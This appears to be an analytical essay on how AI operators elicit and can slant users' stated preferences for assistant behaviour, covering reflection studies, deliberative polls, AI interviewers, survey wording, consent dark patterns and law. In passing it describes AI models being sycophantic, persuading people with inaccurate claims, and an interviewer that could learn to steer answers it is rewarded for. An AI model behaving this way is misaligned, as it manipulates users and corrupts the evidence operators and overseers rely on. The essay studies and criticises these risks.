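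The second study asked nine people whom a self-driving car should put at risk when it can't avoid an accident. The reflective version reached 65%, and the version without the dialogue reached 53%. But people agreed with each other more in this study, and simple networks trained on 30 labels did better than both versions, with 79% for individual networks and 77% for a pooled one. An operator that can get 30 labels from each user may not need the dialogue.

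Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps. One reason to be careful about this conclusion is that their two papers report the same accuracies but describe the comparison differently. According to the 2024 paper, the version without the dialogue used only the explanations people gave before the model made its suggestions, so it also lacked the examples from the fourth step. According to the 2025 paper, it used examples from both stages. If the 2024 description is right, some of the improvement may come from the extra examples.

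The other is that everyone labelled the test recordings after the dialogue. Suppose the model suggests to a participant that picking up rubbish is a sign of respect, and she agrees. She will then label picking up rubbish as respectful, and the full transcript will predict her labels better than what she said before the suggestion. This would happen whether the model had reminded her of something she cares about or talked her into it. In interviews, several participants said the suggestions had led them to revise their definitions, and some had thought about respect in new ways, though at least one was unmoved.

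An operator could tell these apart by giving different users different suggestions at random. If users who hear about rubbish include it in their final definitions, and users who hear about trespassing include that, the definitions come largely from the system. If the two groups reach similar definitions, the order in which they heard the ideas didn't matter much.

The method's best feature is that people can see the system's guess and reject it. The café owner, shown four possible replies to her request for a name, might mark down the one that mentioned a problem with the colour of her sign and approve of the one that mentioned the tax. If the model then guesses that she only wants to hear about problems that cost money, she can answer that she only wants to hear about problems she can still fix, which a record of her clicks would not have shown.

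### The values behind a choice

In the café owner's case, people who say "mention the tax" and people who say "wait until morning" disagree about what the assistant should do, but both may be worried that she will get discouraged. *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, introduces a procedure for finding such shared concerns, called moral graph elicitation. OpenAI funded the work.

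It first shows the participant a difficult message to a chatbot and asks how the chatbot should respond. One message came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model then interviews the participant about the reasons for their answer and what the chatbot should pay attention to. It turns the participant's answers into a *values card*, which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. For the café owner's request, a card called "Bad news she can use" might list problems she can still fix, signs that she is too tired to take them in, and the date by which she must decide.

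In the next stage, participants look at pairs of cards made from other people's answers. For each pair, a language model writes a short story about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on the other in a particular kind of situation. The participant says whether that person has become wiser. Each agreement adds weight to an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows form the *moral graph*. Its top values are those that many arrows lead to, directly or through other cards.

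Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had decided in advance who counted as an expert.

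This result is attractive, because a vote on what to tell the girl would probably have split the sample. However, the interview depends on a theory of what values are. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, treat a value as something a person attends to when choosing, because attending to it is part of how she wants to live. They distinguish values from rules, goals and ideological commitments, and the interviewer looks for the values underneath them. Someone who thinks the chatbot should simply say abortion is wrong may therefore leave with a card about compassion or honest self-examination. She may recognise this as what she really cares about. But if her conviction is a rule and she means it as one, the card leaves out the part that other participants would have disagreed with, and the graph will show more agreement than there is.

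The high approval figures don't settle this, because people gave them straight after a thoughtful conversation about themselves, as Anthropic's first interviewees did. The stories are also a weak point, because a language model can make either of two values sound like the mature one, and people tend to agree with the statement in front of them. If participants also said that someone had grown wiser when the story was reversed, the arrow between those two cards would be very little evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

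### Discussion among users

The café owner might learn more from another café owner than from any model. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, lets people hear from each other. The organisers survey a random sample of people and give them briefing material that advocates of different positions have checked. Participants then spend a day or more talking in small moderated groups and questioning experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards, they answer the original survey again.

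Electricity companies in Texas ran eight deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998 to learn what their customers wanted. Fishkin reports in *When the People Speak* (2009) that the share of customers willing to pay more on their monthly bill for renewable energy rose on average from 52%, about what an ordinary survey would have found, to 84% after deliberation.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab applied the method to AI chatbots in 2023, in an online forum with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A majority in each country thought that AI had a positive impact, and these majorities grew after the discussions. Most participants were also willing to accept chatbots that behave like people or draw on past conversations, as long as users know about it. Approval may have grown because participants thought carefully about good information, but spending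 a weekend on a subject chosen by a company with a chatbot may also have contributed. A before-and-after survey can't separate these two effects.

A randomised experiment can isolate the effect of discussion. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes one in which residents of the New Haven area discussed two local issues in random order. The researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions, so they could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had only prepared for it. Discussion barely changed opinions on expanding the airport, which people already knew about, but it had a much larger effect on opinions about whether towns should share tax revenue, which few had considered. Most questions about an assistant's manner are also ones that few users have considered, so an operator should expect discussion to change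 answers substantially, and the changes to depend heavily on what participants hear.

The views people reach through discussion also depend on who else is in the group. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss political questions with others from their own city. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. A forum for the most devoted users of an AI companion would probably also push them further in the direction they already leaned, and they might sincerely describe the result as their considered view.

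Even a well-run poll reflects the views of people who have been briefed and have discussed the question. If 84% of participants come to want candour, most of the operator's other users may still hold the views that participants started with. Those users haven't endorsed the change, and if the assistant suddenly starts criticising their plans, they may feel that the company imposed it on them. The operator could show them the arguments that changed participants' minds and see whether they have the same effect.

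### Eighty thousand interviews

Interviews with an AI can reach far more people than a weekend forum. In Anthropic's December 2025 study of 80,508 Claude users, its tool Anthropic Interviewer asked everyone a fixed set of questions and chose follow-ups based on their answers. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, gives the wording of three of the questions. The first was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The other two were whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, which 81% said it had, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against the person's vision or values.

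Claude then sorted the transcripts. It gave each person one main wish, but could record several worries.

| Main wish | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% |
| Life management | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

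On average, people raised 2.3 worries. About 10.8% feared that AI is too agreeable, and 11.7% that it is too restricted or timid.

Many people began by talking about productivity. Anthropic reports that when the interviewer asked about the hope behind it and what achieving it would make possible, the wish to automate emails turned out to be a wish to spend more time with family. A white-collar worker in Colombia, for instance, said that AI had let them cook with their mother on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

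The change affects what a company builds. It might add features and encourage longer sessions if people want to get more done, but it should help them finish and leave if they want to be home for dinner.

The follow-up question could well have led people to reflect. Asking what something is for is an ordinary way to get from a means to an end. Market researchers have long used a version of it called laddering, in which they keep asking why a product's features matter to a customer. The interviewer didn't mention family, and professional excellence was still the most common wish after the follow-up.

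But the question assumes that productivity is a means to something else. Someone who just likes doing her job well has to come up with a further purpose, and nobody will question "time with family". Laddering has the same weakness, because people will trace almost any product to happiness or security if the interviewer keeps asking why. Anthropic also had to decide which answer to count, since a person who mentioned emails first and family second wanted both.

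A control group would help show whether the interview brought out a wish the user already had or gave them a new one. The operator could randomly assign users different follow-ups, then ask everyone again a month later on a plain form. The figures below are invented. Each cell gives the share of users who name time with family at the end of the interview, then the share who name it a month later.

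| Follow-up | If the interview brings out the wish | If the question supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, then 10% | 10%, then 10% |
| "Could you say more about that?" | 22%, then 22% | 11%, then 10% |
| "What would that make possible for you?" | 28%, then 25% | 28%, then 11% |
| "What would that make possible at work?" | 18%, then 22% | 4%, then 10% |

In the first column, any invitation to think further leads more people to mention their families, and most of them still do a month later. In the second, people's answers change according to which follow-up question they get, then return to what they were at first. Real results would probably fall between the two. Whoever categorises the answers shouldn't see which follow-up a person got, since including "What would that make possible for you?" may bias a model towards finding a deeper wish in the reply.

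A control group can't correct for the sample's bias towards people who already liked Claude. Anthropic also acknowledges that asking about hopes before worries may have encouraged positive answers, and that people may have put less effort into the question about worries because it came later.

### What ten minutes of conversation can do

An interviewer can influence people even when nobody intends it. In September 2026, Rahman, Sadek and Desai asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers in three real dilemmas (*Deflecting the Value Compass*, 2026). In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

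After each piece of advice, participants filled in a values questionnaire. They read short portraits of people and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. The researchers calculated a score for *personal focus*, the weight someone gives to independence and success minus the weight they give to security, tradition and the welfare of others. They split the questionnaire into three equivalent parts, so nobody rated the same portrait twice.

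The procedure differed between groups only during the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The models had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

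| Model | Extra rise in personal focus, in scale points | In standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

A shift of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to above roughly 64–70% of it. Nearly all of the shift came from people giving success and status higher priority. They didn't report caring much less about others. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared.

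Rahman and colleagues can't say whether the models' replies caused the shift or whether thinking about a dilemma for longer did, because the conversations took several minutes longer than the reading and participants had to write as well as read. If the extra thinking caused it, talking to a human interviewer or writing in a notebook might have had the same effect. Participants were also advising strangers, so the result may not carry over to decisions about their own lives.

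For an operator that uses an AI interviewer, the timing matters more than the cause. A profile of someone's values drawn from a conversation describes her when the conversation is influencing her most. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, by some independent method, or again after a delay. A delayed measurement is easy to add. If the café owner tells the interviewer that success matters most to her, the operator can ask her the same question on a form the following week and treat her first answer as provisional until then.

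People rated all three models favourably, and their ratings didn't predict whose values had shifted, so asking participants whether they liked the interviewer won't detect these shifts.

The experiment doesn't explain Anthropic's finding about family, because the shift went the other way, towards personal success. It also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who found that talking to a model left people's judgements unchanged. But their models only asked questions, while those in this experiment also offered considerations of their own, and a change in someone's general priorities needn't alter her verdict on an email address. An interviewer that sticks to short questions may therefore be safer than one that helps people think, though nobody has compared the two directly. (An operator could also use such influence on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

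### Rules that users set for themselves

A user can also reflect by looking at what she has done and deciding whether she wants to keep doing it. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a dashboard that helps people reflect on how they use Claude. Critics objected that the dashboard also promotes the use of Claude.

Research on phones suggests that letting people set limits reduces their use more than a record of use alone. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song had about 2,000 Americans install an app that tracked how they used their phones. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits for particular apps, and used social media and other tempting apps about 16% less than those who couldn't. Nobody paid them to set limits, so evidently many people wanted to use these apps less than they did.

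For the café owner, a useful summary might show that she asked for more names after midnight on nine of the last twelve nights, despite a note in her settings that she wants to stop after a few. She could then delete the note if browsing names helps her relax, or turn it into a limit. Either choice would be better evidence of what she wants than the note or the record, because she would have made it knowing that the two conflict.

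Whether the critics' objection holds depends on what a summary includes. "You finished fourteen tasks this month" and "You were here after midnight on nine nights" could both describe the same user, but the first sounds like an advertisement. If an operator shows only achievements, users will answer just after reading a list of reasons to stay. The operator could instead let users choose what their summary covers, or pair each figure on what they got done with one on the time and effort it took. A user who sees that an hour with the assistant saves her an afternoon may decide to use it more. That decision can be as reflective as cutting down, so lower use isn't the right measure of success.

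A limit also needs a rule for changing it. If the café owner can lift hers with one click, she will probably do so at midnight, when she most wants another name. If a change only takes effect the next day, the choice she made in the morning overrides what she wants at night. That seems harmless when she wants ten more names, but it might not be when she is frightened about money and wants someone to talk to. An operator that fixes the delay for everyone decides which of her preferences takes priority. It could instead ask her to choose the delay when she sets the limit, and to name the kinds of conversation it shouldn't apply to.

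## How an operator can obtain the answer it prefers

Suppose the company behind the café owner's assistant has noticed that users of a supportive version keep their subscriptions longer than users of a candid one. It wants to make the supportive version the default, and a survey in which users asked for support would help it justify that choice. Managers could show the survey to colleagues who think the assistant should mention the missing tax. If a regulator asked why the assistant keeps quiet about mistakes, the company could reply that its customers prefer this. If a user complained, the company could tell her that people like her had asked for it, even though their answers don't amount to her consent.

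An operator can get the answer it prefers by manipulating the survey, as when a manager who knows that users are evenly split picks a question that hides this. But people who think they are doing honest research can get much the same result. Suppose someone on the team drafts "Should the assistant hide its doubts from you?", and a colleague rightly objects that "hide" is a loaded word. Nobody objects to "helping" in "Should the assistant get on with helping you?", because everyone on the team already thinks of support as help.

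Peter Ditto and David Lopez found a similar imbalance in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper that supposedly revealed an enzyme deficiency. Students who got bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. A product team that hopes users prefer support may likewise recheck its question when they ask for candour but not when they ask for support. The published survey would look the same whether the team did this deliberately or without realising it, so showing that a question favours the company doesn't show that anyone meant it to.

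### The question and its wording

The operator first chooses what to ask about. It can ask "Should the assistant respect your decisions?" and never ask whether the assistant should mention a mistake that could cost someone their savings. The café owner would probably say yes to the first, thinking of decisions like the colour of her sign. The operator could then quote her answer to defend an assistant that doesn't mention the tax.

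Even after it settles on a topic, the operator can choose among many wordings that all seem fair. Suppose that 50% of users favour support, averaged over all the reasonable ways of asking, and that each wording moves the result up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The team writes 20 wordings, tries each on a large sample, and keeps the one that gets the most support. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected result for the winning wording is

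50% + 1.87 × 5 points ≈ 59%

| Wordings tried | Average support under the most favourable one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 100 | 63% |

If a company tries 20 wordings, there is a 97% chance that at least one shows more than 55% support. If it then puts the wording with the most support to 10,000 users, it can truthfully report about 59% with a margin of error of one point, because the margin of error covers only chance variation in who answered, not the effect of the wording. A rival team that preferred candour could search the same 20 wordings and report that about 59% of users want candour.

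Small trials make this worse. If only 100 people see each wording, chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest result averages 63%. About half of its lead over 50% is luck, so the same question would get about 57% in a large sample. A company that reports the trial instead of repeating it gains another six points. The company gains less from choosing among the 20 wordings if they are close variants, because their results will differ less.

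Apple, for example, asks iPhone users about advertising in two ways, one for other companies' apps and one for its own. Since 2021, it has required apps to ask users for permission to "track" them before following them across other companies' apps and websites. Apple's prompt for ads in its own apps describes the benefits of personalised ads and makes the option to agree more prominent. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, randomly showed one style or the other to 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain. With the style Apple uses for itself, 25% said they would agree, compared with 13% with the style it requires of others.

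Two of the researchers worked for Meta, which sells personalised ads, and the participants only said what they would do. The prompts differ in layout as well as wording, and in practice they cover different uses of data, since Apple's prompt is about what people do in its own services. Baviskar and colleagues note that Apple says it didn't run comparative tests when it designed the prompts. If that's true, the gap didn't come from a search like the one in the example, and a company may not need to test 20 wordings if its first draft already suits it.

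App developers control much less. They can add one line to the tracking prompt and show their own screen before it. DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell (2021), in *Ask App Not to Track*, found that 23.1% of the popular apps that asked to track people used such a screen. They also had 950 people try a news app with one of nine versions of the request. Agreement did not differ significantly between lines that stressed benefits and lines that stressed drawbacks. People who saw the extra screen agreed slightly less often, though this could have been chance. With only about 105 people per version, the experiment could have missed an effect of 10 percentage points. A columnist in the trade publication AdExchanger claims that these screens raise consent and mentions an app that reached 65%, but without a comparison group that figure is weak evidence.

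Some developers evidently try to influence the answer with the text they are allowed to add. Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues analysed 4,000 apps in *ATTention Please! An Investigation of the App Tracking Transparency Permission* and found that 59% of the prompts had text that misled people, offered them incentives, confused them or left out the purpose. If DeGiulio and colleagues are right that the added text hardly matters, this may be because Apple fixes the main question and both buttons. An operator that surveys its own users controls the question and the buttons as well as any added text.

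### The answers on offer

An operator could ask users to choose between "supportive" and "critical" and leave out "supportive, but tells me about mistakes that would cost me money", which many people might prefer to both. It could also make "supportive" the default, so that anyone who wants candour has to change the setting.

Experiments on cookie notices, which ask website visitors for permission to store small files that can track them, show how much this can matter. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested these notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In one experiment, some visitors could accept or refuse each type of cookie, or each company that set them, by ticking boxes. Fewer than 0.1% accepted everything when the boxes started empty, compared with about 30% on mobile devices and 10% on desktop computers when the boxes were already ticked.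 In a separate experiment, changing whether the notice mentioned "cookies" or "your data" made only a small difference.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested whether making it harder to refuse affects how often people consent. They had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22–23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later page. Listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered the rate by 8–20 points. Most participants were young and well educated, but each saw every design, so differences between participants don't explain the effect.

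Afterwards, the researchers showed participants a picture of their choices and asked whether these matched their ideal settings. Eleven disagreed to some extent, and another eleven only somewhat agreed. The most common explanation was the design of the pop-ups, which got in the way of what people were trying to do. People can also misunderstand the alternative. In a follow-up survey by Utz and colleagues, 28 of 94 people expected that declining cookies would keep them out of the website. The café owner might leave her assistant on "supportive" because she thinks the candid version would refuse to help with names until she fixed her figures.

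### When the operator asks, and whom

The operator could ask the café owner about support right after an encouraging conversation, when she is grateful, or wait until her tax bill arrives. Asking right away can be justified because people remember a conversation best when it has just ended. Companies that advise app developers already treat timing as something to optimise. Playwire, which sells advertising services, says that tracking requests shown as soon as an app opens get the lowest consent rates, often below 15%, though this is a vendor's claim, not an experimental result.

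An operator can also keep asking users until they give the answer it prefers. If users who choose candour get the question again next month, and users who choose support never do, the share choosing support can rise but not fall. Apple appears to have blocked a version of this. According to Adjust, which sells software for measuring app advertising, developers reported that Apple had rejected an app that showed another prompt after a user refused.

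Heavy users answer more surveys than other people, which favours whatever they like. Even a perfect sample of current customers leaves out everyone who has left. Suppose 1,000 people have used the assistant and 200 of them cancelled after losing money because of a mistake it hadn't mentioned. If 60% of the remaining 800 want support and none of the 200 do, a survey of subscribers will show 60%, although only 48% of the original 1,000 want it. Surveying current subscribers is normal practice, so the team wouldn't have to defend leaving out the others.

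### Which result counts, and what the company calls it

Facebook used to let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if more than 30% of them took part. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), only 0.32% of about 200 million users voted in April 2009, and about three-quarters of those voters chose the company's new terms. Facebook said it would treat the result as valid despite the threshold.

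In December 2012, Facebook users voted against the company's proposed policy changes. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), Facebook's account of the vote, reports that 589,141 of the 668,872 people who voted, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing policies. Facebook had more than a billion users by then, so a binding result would have needed over 300 million votes. This time the company applied the threshold and adopted its changes. *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reports that one of them took away users' power to vote on policy. Roughly the same number of people had voted in 2009, when turnout was 0.32% of 200 million users, or about 640,000.

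Facebook had arguments on its side. It had published the rule in advance, and Schrage says it told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds. A turnout below 0.1% is also weak evidence of what a billion people want, especially when the voters are self-selected. But so was the turnout in 2009. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported in 2009 that the company planned to lower the turnout threshold, yet it was still 30% in 2012. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that 30% in a single week was very hard to reach, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*. During an earlier vote in 2012, a critic writing for the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out that Facebook notified only the roughly 2 million people who followed its governance page.

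An AI company could do the same with a survey instead of a vote. It could announce the result if 59% choose support, but if 59% choose candour, it could note that only 3% of users answered and call the survey exploratory. Both descriptions would be accurate, but the company would never publish a result that went against it.

A percentage also depends on which people it counts. In the German experiment, most visitors who saw pre-ticked boxes did not accept everything. But on one version of the notice, 84% of those who either accepted or declined everything had accepted. The website could truthfully have reported that most visitors did not consent, or that most of those who made a clear choice did. Nouwens and colleagues mention a report from Quantcast, a large supplier of consent pop-ups, that over 90% of users had consented. Of the 279 British sites they examined with Quantcast's pop-ups,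 only 26% met three basic legal conditions, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. The 90% figure alone doesn't show how many users had an easy way to refuse.

Finally, the company decides how to describe the result. "Given these two options, 59% of subscribers preferred that the assistant help without raising the mistake" can become "Most users want a supportive assistant". A press officer may make this change only so that the sentence is easier to read, but the shorter version leaves out the mistake, which is the part users might have wanted to reconsider.

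### What an AI product adds

An operator can have a language model write 20 wordings of a question in seconds, and can compare them with the software used to compare two versions of a product. It could also choose a different wording for each user. In the earlier example, 44% of the population choose candour under either wording, 12% choose support under either, 34% go along with the wording and 10% go against it. If everyone gets the question about whether the assistant should "stop to criticise your plan", 46% choose support. But if the operator could predict who reacts against that wording, it could give those people the other question, and they would choose support too. Support would rise to 12% + 34% + 10% = 56%, a majority, although nobody's views had changed.

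To do this, the operator would have to guess correctly how each user reacts, which may be hard even with months of conversations to learn from. But the same result can occur without anyone intending it. If the operator sets the software to find the wording that gets the most people to finish the survey, it may learn to show each user the question she finds most agreeable.

An operator can also have the product itself conduct the interview. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney found that people rated a computer they had worked with more highly when that computer asked the questions than when they answered on a different computer or on paper. The café owner is likely to be at least as polite to an assistant that has spent an hour helping her choose a name and then asks whether she would like it to be more critical. Anthropic has used Claude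 both to interview Claude's users and to sort their answers, so any slant in how Claude understands "supportive" could affect the results twice.

The assistant may also be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and been paid to research them. On a 100-point scale, the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

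In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

The AI seems to have had an advantage because it could say more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An interviewer that explains the options at length before asking about them would have the same advantage as the unrestricted models.

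Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an operator that records the answer as soon as the conversation ends would measure the effect before it faded.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't study surveys, and they told their models to persuade. An operator would presumably tell its interviewer to stay neutral, but Rahman and colleagues found that people's stated values shifted after conversations with models told not to promote any. The danger is greatest if an operator rewards its interviewer for getting particular answers, because the interviewer could learn to argue for them without being told to.

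### What OpenAI has said its users want

OpenAI has cited its users' wishes when making contested changes. In August 2025, about a week after launching GPT-5, it said it was making the model warmer and friendlier because of feedback that the model seemed too formal. In October, Sam Altman announced plans to let ChatGPT act more like a friend for people who wanted that, and to allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. OpenAI also pointed to low use of GPT-4o when retiring it.

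These statements show that OpenAI appealed to what users wanted, but not that it slanted a question. The announcement about warmth didn't say how many people had complained or what everyone else thought. Some of the feedback came from the public protests over GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't organise. In April, OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update that users had preferred in tests, which also counts against the idea that it simply uses whichever evidence favours engagement.

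OpenAI answered some of the likely criticism in advance by saying that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy after it made GPT-5 warmer. That addresses whether the change was harmful, but not whether most users wanted it. Altman said that ChatGPT would act like a friend only for people who wanted this, "not because we are usage-maxxing". Outsiders can't check his motive, but offering companionship to people who ask for it requires less evidence than making the assistant warmer for everyone by default, because the company only has to show that some people want it and isn't deciding for users who never said anything.

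### What the law covers

European law is strictest about consent to the use of personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". A pre-ticked box doesn't count, and people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. When Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 popular British sites in 2019, only 11.8% met their three basic conditions for compliance. But regulators can impose large fines. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions one of €150 million against Google for showing people a choice only after a further click.

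An operator that surveys users about candour isn't asking for consent to use their data. The GDPR requires companies to handle personal data fairly, which might matter if the answers are linked to named users, but it has no specific rule on slanted questions about a product. Consent would become an issue if the operator treated "I'd like a more personal assistant" as permission to keep the café owner's conversations.

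Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act is broader. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) suggests that research on cookie notices helped inspire this restriction. A slanted questionnaire could count as such an interface. However, the article applies to services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't obviously qualify. The article also excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or the EU's main law on unfair selling.

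Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A persuasive AI interviewer might qualify as manipulative, but the harm would be hard to prove. The café owner loses her savings months after she tells the interviewer that she wants support, partly because of a default that thousands of other people's answers helped to justify.

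On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), it would ban "dark patterns", designs that deceive or manipulate consumers or distort their economic behaviour. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists examples including pre-ticked boxes and designs that shame people for not choosing what suits the business. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal, and there is no timetable.

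The proposal would also require a business whose AI agent makes contracts for people to ask them, when they first use it, whether they want to confirm every contract or only some, and to let them change their answer at any time. Companies would also have to let adults switch off features that simulate personal relationships, as Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains. This would give users more control, but an operator could leave such features on by default and then cite the small number of people who switched them off as evidence that users want them.

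The proposed ban may or may not apply to surveys. Legal 500 describes it as covering designs that manipulate consumers into decisions they would not otherwise take, which could include choosing a survey answer. But the law it would replace concerns decisions such as whether to buy, pay or cancel, and a court might read the new law in the same way.

The United States has no general federal law against dark patterns, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. California and some other states don't recognise consent to data use that a company obtained through dark patterns. If 59% of respondents chose support, a statement saying so would be difficult to call deceptive. The case for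 deception would be stronger if the operator advertised that its users had asked for an assistant that ignores mistakes.

The DETOUR Act, a bill that two senators introduced in 2019, might have come closer to covering surveys, but it lapsed without becoming law. It would have forbidden large online companies to impair users' choices to obtain "consent or user data", and survey answers are arguably user data. It would also have required informed consent for behavioural experiments on users, and that rule might have covered secret tests of 20 wordings.

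Most of these rules protect people from being tricked into a bad decision about their own money, contracts or data. The person who answers a slanted survey may lose nothing, while the people it harms may never have seen the question. If the café owner lost her savings because the assistant didn't mention the tax, she might have grounds to complain about its advice. But she would find it hard to complain about a survey that other people had answered, even if it was the reason the assistant didn't mention the tax.

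## Checks on the questioner, and what to do when answers conflict

The law rarely covers slanted surveys, so protection against them has to come mostly from how an operator runs its surveys and who else can see or change them. The United States government faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when the answers to a survey could cost an oil company billions of dollars.

### The NOAA panel

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Many Americans who would never visit the area cared about the damage, but no market price measures that kind of loss. Economists estimate it with *contingent valuation*. They describe a plan, such as escort ships that would prevent another spill, and ask people whether they would pay a certain amount for it. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, recalls that he and colleagues ran a survey for the state of Alaska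 and estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. The direct loss from missed recreation was about $4 million.

Exxon settled for roughly $3 billion, and researchers it had sponsored argued at a conference that contingent valuation was unreliable. NOAA, the federal agency for oceans and the atmosphere, had to write rules for assessing the damage from oil spills, so it asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates whether courts could use such surveys. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, answered that a good survey could be the starting point for a court's assessment. Their main rules were to:

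- describe the plan accurately and ask people to vote for or against it at a stated price, instead of naming a sum themselves;
- offer a "no answer" option, and ask people to explain their votes;
- publish the exact wording and order of the questions and the rate of refusals, and make the data available;
- have both sides in the lawsuit approve the critical features in advance where possible, and use arbitration or experiments to settle disagreements;
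- make the survey's designers prove that it is reliable.

Designers had to show, among other things, that people would pay more to prevent more damage. In one earlier study, people offered as much on average to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. An AI operator could similarly check whether users object more to an assistant that keeps quiet about a missing tax than to one that keeps quiet about a spelling mistake on the café's menu. If they object equally, they are probably reacting to the word "mistake" rather than to how serious the mistake is.

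The panel also wanted conservative designs. Because people tend to overstate what they would pay, Arrow and colleagues preferred the option that would lower the estimate when a design choice was unclear. They recommended asking what people would pay to prevent a future spill, although they acknowledged that the correct measure of harm already done is the compensation people would accept, which is usually higher. Conservative designs make a large estimate more believable, but they favour the oil company, which pays less if the estimate is low.

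An operator that earns more from a supportive assistant could make its survey conservative by settling each unclear design choice in favour of candour. If most users still chose support, critics could hardly attribute the result to the survey's design. But if most chose candour, the operator would have learned little, because it had tilted the survey that way.

Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996), in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*, reported the first survey that followed the NOAA panel's guidelines and tested whether people would pay more to prevent more damage. Californians would pay at least $63 on average to help four species that would otherwise take 50 years to recover from pollution, and at least $34 for two species that would take 15 years. In a related study, adding a "would not vote" option, a secret ballot or both made no significant difference to support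 for the plan in 11 of 12 comparisons. But Carson and colleagues counted people who chose "would not vote" as opponents. They also didn't test the rule that would do most to restrain a biased questioner, advance approval by both sides, because they marked it as irrelevant to their surveys.

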